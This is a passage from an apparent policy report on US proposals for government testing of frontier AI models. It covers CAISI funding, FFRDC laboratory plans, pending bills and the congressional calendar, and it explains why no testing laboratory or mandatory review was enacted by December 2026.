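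Congress could instead reward developers that volunteer for evaluation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* supports a system in which the government sets safety standards and licenses private organizations to check models against them. Companies that opted in would gain a trusted label and more legal certainty. This should appeal to developers that expect to pass, but the developer with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to stay out, unless the legal benefits were too large to give up.

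The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on audits and transparency, would also rely on licensed private verifiers. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the developers would pay the verifiers, which could lead the verifiers to approve models without real scrutiny. The bill also doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether a model is safe enough. Sexton wants a mandatory review that can block a launch, run by either CAISI or private verifiers.

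A power to block launches would make political independence much more important. An administration that disliked a company could keep its products off the market by citing a test result or endlessly demanding more tests. Sexton recognizes this danger and hopes that clear legal procedures and private verifiers would reduce it, though under the FRONTIER Act a member of the president's cabinet would still make the final decision.

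Congress could require developers to submit their models for testing without giving the laboratory the power to restrict those models. The laboratory would report its findings, and any restriction would need separate legal authority. The law could let CAISI designate an FFRDC to carry out the tests. It could also give the laboratory a right to publish its unclassified findings, which the sponsor could not take away in the next contract. The White House could still ignore a finding, but it would be harder to keep the finding secret.

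## Why none was enacted by December 2026

Only Congress can require developers to submit their models for testing, but a federal agency could have set up a laboratory without a new law. By early December 2026, neither had happened. The table lists the plans for government testing by date. The bills marked "pending" will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless they become law first.

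| Date | Proposal and author | Form | Furthest stage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Manhattan Project for AI safety (Samuel Hammond) | Public-private venture under Energy or another civilian agency | Essay | Not adopted |
| October 2023 | AI Lead Rapid Response Team (NAIAC) | Team at an existing FFRDC | Advice to the president | Not adopted |
| October 2023 | TEST AI Act (Luján) | Testbeds run by NIST and Energy | Sent to the full Senate, December 2024 | Lapsed January 2025 |
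| April 2024 | Future of AI Innovation Act (Young, Cantwell) | Legal basis for the AI Safety Institute | Approved by the Senate Commerce Committee, July 2024 | Lapsed January 2025 |
| July 2024 | Department of Energy AI Act (Manchin, Murkowski) | Research centers and a risk program at Energy | Sent to the full Senate, November 2024 | Lapsed January 2025 |
| September 2024 | AI Advancement and Reliability Act (House Science Committee) | Center for evaluating AI | Approved by the committee | Lapsed January 2025 |
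| December 2024 | AI Safety Review Office (Romney and others) | Regulator in Commerce | Proposed in the Senate | Lapsed January 2025 |
| May 2025 | TEST AI Act, second version (Luján) | NIST program using Energy's facilities | Introduced | Pending |
| Mid-2025 | CAISI+ (FAS) | Much larger CAISI | Memo | Not adopted |
| July 2025 to April 2026 | National AI Laboratory and TACK (FAS) | New FFRDC under Commerce | Memo | Not adopted |
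| September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Mandatory testing by Energy | Introduced | Pending |
| February 2026 | Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 3952 (Young, Cantwell) | Legal basis for CAISI, plus testbeds | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee | Pending |
| April 2026 | American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516 (Lieu, Obernolte) | Legal basis for CAISI in a broad AI bill | Introduced | Pending |
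| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | CAISI as supervisor of private auditors | Discussion draft | Parts became separate bills |
| June 2026 | AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 (Obernolte) | Legal basis for CAISI | Approved by the House Science Committee, 29–0 | Pending |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Introduced | Pending |
| October 2026 | Outside assessors for Defense (Liu, FAS) | Existing defense FFRDCs | Memo | No sign of adoption |

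### The congressional calendar

A bill that has not become law when a two-year Congress ends must be reintroduced in the next one. All five of the 2023 and 2024 bills in the table expired this way on 3 January 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee had approved both the TEST AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act on 31 July 2024, but it did not send the TEST AI Act to the full Senate until December.

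Starting again delayed the bills and lost them some of their sponsors. Manchin and Romney left the Senate that January, and Representative Williams, who had introduced the House version of the Energy bill, had lost his seat. All four sponsors of the Future of AI Innovation Act were still in the Senate, but they did not reintroduce it until February 2026, more than a year into the new Congress. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day they reintroduced it, according to U.S. Congress' *S. 3952* (2026).

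That committee had a new chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, who had much control over which bills got a vote. In September 2026 he was working on a different AI bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Cruz's committee might hold a session to vote on AI bills, but that he doubted the parties would agree. Cantwell, a sponsor of S. 3952 and the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of those negotiations.

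H.R. 9363 had better prospects in the House. The U.S. House of Representatives lists Brian Babin, the chairman of the committee that considered it, among the bill's sponsors, and no committee member voted against it. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, hoped the full House would take up this bill and nine others before the end of the Congress, according to her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage*. In August the bill-tracking site Modern Action still showed the June committee vote as the latest action.

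The 29–0 vote is good evidence that both parties can accept a small, voluntary testing center, but weak evidence of support for a laboratory, because members had left the hardest questions out. Obernolte withdrew his amendments on money and hiring. Valerie Foushee withdrew one that would have added assessments of AI's risks to children, according to the House Science Committee. Lofgren complained that Republicans had kept some Democratic ideas out of the session by threatening to drop whole bills. In one such case, reported by Roll Call, Representative Luz Rivas said the majority had threatened to pull a bill on data centers if she offered an amendment to it.

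The calendar alone doesn't explain much about why the 2024 bills lapsed. Congress can pass a bill within days if its leaders want to, and they had five months after the committee votes of July 2024. Bills that run out of time are mostly ones that the leaders have not made a priority.

Congress passes a defense bill nearly every year and often attaches unrelated measures to it, so the bill offered a late opportunity in 2026. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had already tried to add an AI measure. By mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The full Senate still had to act, and the two chambers then had to agree on a text. H.R. 9363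 is probably small and uncontroversial enough to attach to such a bill. S. 2938, with its fines of at least $1 million a day, would be much harder to add.

### CAISI's money

For fiscal 2026, Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of its AI money on CAISI, according to the text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Mistaking the $55 million for CAISI's budget overstates that budget by a factor of at least 5.5.

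Both numbers come from an explanatory statement that accompanied the funding act, not from the act. According to the Congressional Record's *Volume 172, Number 5* (2026), the act gives the statement the same effect on how agencies allocate the money as a formal agreement between House and Senate negotiators. NIST therefore could not treat the $10 million limit as optional.

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, far more than President Trump had requested, and both chambers passed the funding by large majorities, but CAISI could receive at most about half of 1% of that money. The same act provided $30 million for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power and data. Congress had not yet passed a law establishing that program either, so the lack of an authorization does not explain why CAISI got so little.

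For fiscal 2027, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million for CAISI, but that money would also have to fund a new grant program on AI chip security and location verification. If the grants took the whole increase, CAISI would have no more money than before to test models. Even without the grants, $15 million would pay for only about 25 people, at roughly $600,000 per person including computing.

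The committee's other choices give some idea of how it ranked CAISI. It recommended up to $8 million for training first responders to use drones, more than half of CAISI's maximum. It also wanted to cut NIST's construction budget by $298 million, to about $88 million, less than the lowest estimate for setting up CAISI+.

The committee gave NIST more AI work at the same time. Within 180 days of the bill's enactment, NIST would have to write guidance on the risks of open-source models and a voluntary framework for securing AI systems throughout their use. CAISI's staff would probably do some of this work, which would leave them less time to test frontier models.

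The Senate's bill for Commerce, Justice and the science agencies would provide $81.06 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The lowest running cost for CAISI+, $67 million, is less than 0.1% of that total. Congress could afford a much larger testing office, but appropriators would have to take the money from something else or persuade their colleagues to raise the total.

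Congress had not settled any of CAISI's fiscal 2027 funding by late November. The fiscal year had begun on 1 October, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release five of its funding bills until 12 November. Later that month, Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defense spending subcommittee, said Congress still had to agree on the year's appropriations, according to Beinart's *Coons* (2026). A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws generally keep agencies at the previous year's funding level and stop them from starting new programs, so even a commerce secretary who wanted a laboratory would have had trouble launching one that autumn.

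Congress had also been late with the previous year's funding, passing the 2026 act in January, more than three months into the fiscal year and after a record-breaking government shutdown. Two late budgets in a row would make it harder for Commerce to promise a new FFRDC steady support.

CAISI's shortage of money is clearly documented. The claim that this shortage stopped the bigger plans is an inference, though a fairly good one for H.R. 9363, given Babin's caution about raising the amount. Money explains less about S. 2938 and the TEST AI Act, since neither authorizes any spending and neither had moved past introduction in this Congress.

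### What the administration did instead

The Commerce Department already had the power to create a National AI Laboratory, so Congress cannot be blamed for the absence of one. The department's first public step would have been a notice of intent, but there is no sign of one in coverage of its AI work in 2026. This is weaker evidence than a complete search of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but such notices are meant to attract comments, and one announcing a new federal AI laboratory would probably have attracted many.

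Even a quick decision would not have produced a working laboratory by now. At the pace of the Commerce Department's cybersecurity center, a notice published alongside the AI Action Plan in July 2025 would have led to a signed contract only in December 2026. No such notice was published, which is therefore more significant than the fact that no laboratory has been built.

Commerce did open a center with a similar name, the National AI Center in San Francisco. It began work in March 2026 to support the American AI Exports Program, which Trump had created by executive order in July 2025. *Commerce Department Expands National AI Center's Role* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that by August the center was also helping AI companies work directly with federal agencies. Moksh Jawa, the department's chief technology officer, said Commerce chose San Francisco because the leading AI companies are nearby.

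The center does a little of what FAS wanted from its laboratory, which was also supposed to help sell American AI abroad and advise federal buyers. But Jawa described the center as a place for building relationships with companies and did not mention testing their models. A buyer from another agency could meet a developer there but would still need someone else to check the developer's claims.

The White House's main new body was the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*, 2026), as well as Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led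 by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

The force's job is to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the country in the lead. It is also supposed to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and the public, including consumer and religious groups. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Reporting to them could speed up decisions when agencies disagree about a model, but a committee of senior officials cannot test models itself and would need results from CAISI, the NSA or someone else.

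Scott Kupor's appointment to the force could help the testers at CAISI, where slow hiring and low pay are among the biggest problems. Kupor runs the federal personnel office and could push for faster hiring and wider use of existing exceptions to the pay rules. The announcement of the force included no commitment to either.

Trump's public comments partly explain the administration's attitude. In September he called the alarm about AI a "hoax", argued that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed, and said the government already had enormous power over the companies. He was opposing new restrictions, but not necessarily a laboratory, which could test models without restricting anyone. His own Action Plan had asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models.

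It seems more likely that the administration wanted testing under its direct control. Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA's director final authority over which models count as covered, officials planned to move CAISI's leaders to the White House, and an intelligence chief now leads the coordinating force. A laboratory with an outside operator and a five-year agreement would have been harder to direct. This is an inference from the administration's actions, since it has not publicly explained why it did not choose an FFRDC. A simpler possibility is that a laboratory would have taken too long to be useful in the crises of 2026.

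### Rival designs in Congress

By September there were many AI bills, but none seemed to have enough support to pass, according to Roll Call. The broadest was the plan by Obernolte and Trahan, which would have put CAISI into law and overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Some Democrats and safety advocates disliked the override. When the draft came out in June, a safety group also complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

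The dispute was mainly about whether a national standard should override state AI laws, not how to test a model. States had started to regulate AI, and developers preferred one national rule to many different ones. A Democrat who liked CAISI might still refuse to give up a state's protections in exchange for a weak national standard, which was roughly Cantwell's position. Putting CAISI in a separate bill avoided the dispute, and the unanimous committee vote suggests that this worked up to a point. But it also gave companies less reason to push for the bill, since it no longer included the override.

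Supporters of testing also disagreed about who should be in charge. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department. Lieu had put CAISI into his April bill with Obernolte, and by September he was promoting another bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. That bill would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch" and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them shut down. Trahan wanted the Commerce Department in charge so that the work would happen in public and not inside the national security agencies.

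Some of these designs could coexist. CAISI could run voluntary tests for Commerce while Energy ran mandatory ones, though developers would complain about being tested twice. A shutdown power would make good testing more valuable, because an official would want evidence before ordering a company to switch off a product that millions of people use. But each bill needed hearings, committee time and a place on the floor schedule, and few weeks were left.

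The split among supporters is documented, but its effect on the outcome is harder to judge because many Republican leaders were not looking for the best design. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could police themselves and that a moratorium would give China the lead. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not see a solution ready for a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch on the day the report was published, although the industry's warnings were widely covered in the news.

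Even if every supporter of testing had agreed on a single bill, it would have needed time from these leaders and probably Trump's signature. A united campaign might have got a modest bill like H.R. 9363 through, but it seems very unlikely that it would have got mandatory testing past a president who was calling the danger a hoax.

Hawley took a more generous view of the administration, which he thought was already doing some testing informally. He was glad about that and wanted a law to make sure it continued. His comment also suggests why some members of Congress felt little urgency. If the NSA and CAISI were already examining the most dangerous models, it could seem reasonable to leave a new institution for later, though CAISI's troubled year was a good reason not to wait.

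### Parts that survived in other forms

Several of the plans were partly carried out without becoming law. The Genesis Mission includes much of the scientific program proposed in the Department of Energy AI Act, but not its testing of dangerous abilities. Part of Manchin's idea is also before Congress again, because the American Leadership in AI Act contains an Energy Department AI research program, according to the bill text from Rep. Lieu's office (2026).

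NIST opened a testbed in July 2026 even though the TEST AI Act had not been enacted, and CAISI got permission to test some companies' models in classified settings, as the CAISI+ plan had proposed. House appropriators encouraged NIST to support university testbeds with industry and the national laboratories, but set aside no specific sum for them. MITRE's two AI centers do a little of the work FAS wanted a new FFRDC to do.

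The incident catalog that NAIAC wanted in 2023 has progressed fairly well. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute already handles reports of AI flaws, and in June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a separate bill, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. The bill would direct NIST to set up a voluntary reporting program and a national database, with advice from the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Like H.R. 9363, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

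Hammond's plan would have let academics study large models on government computers. The National AI Research Resource offers them a more modest version of this. On the same day, the committee approved a bill to make the resource permanent, also by 29–0. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, worried that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only in private at large companies.

All of these pieces fit within existing budgets or legal powers, or rely on companies' voluntary help. The expensive and compulsory parts have made much less progress. No agency has announced a facility secure enough to hold the weights of the leading models, which CAISI+ would have required, and developers still have no general legal duty to let the government test a model before release.
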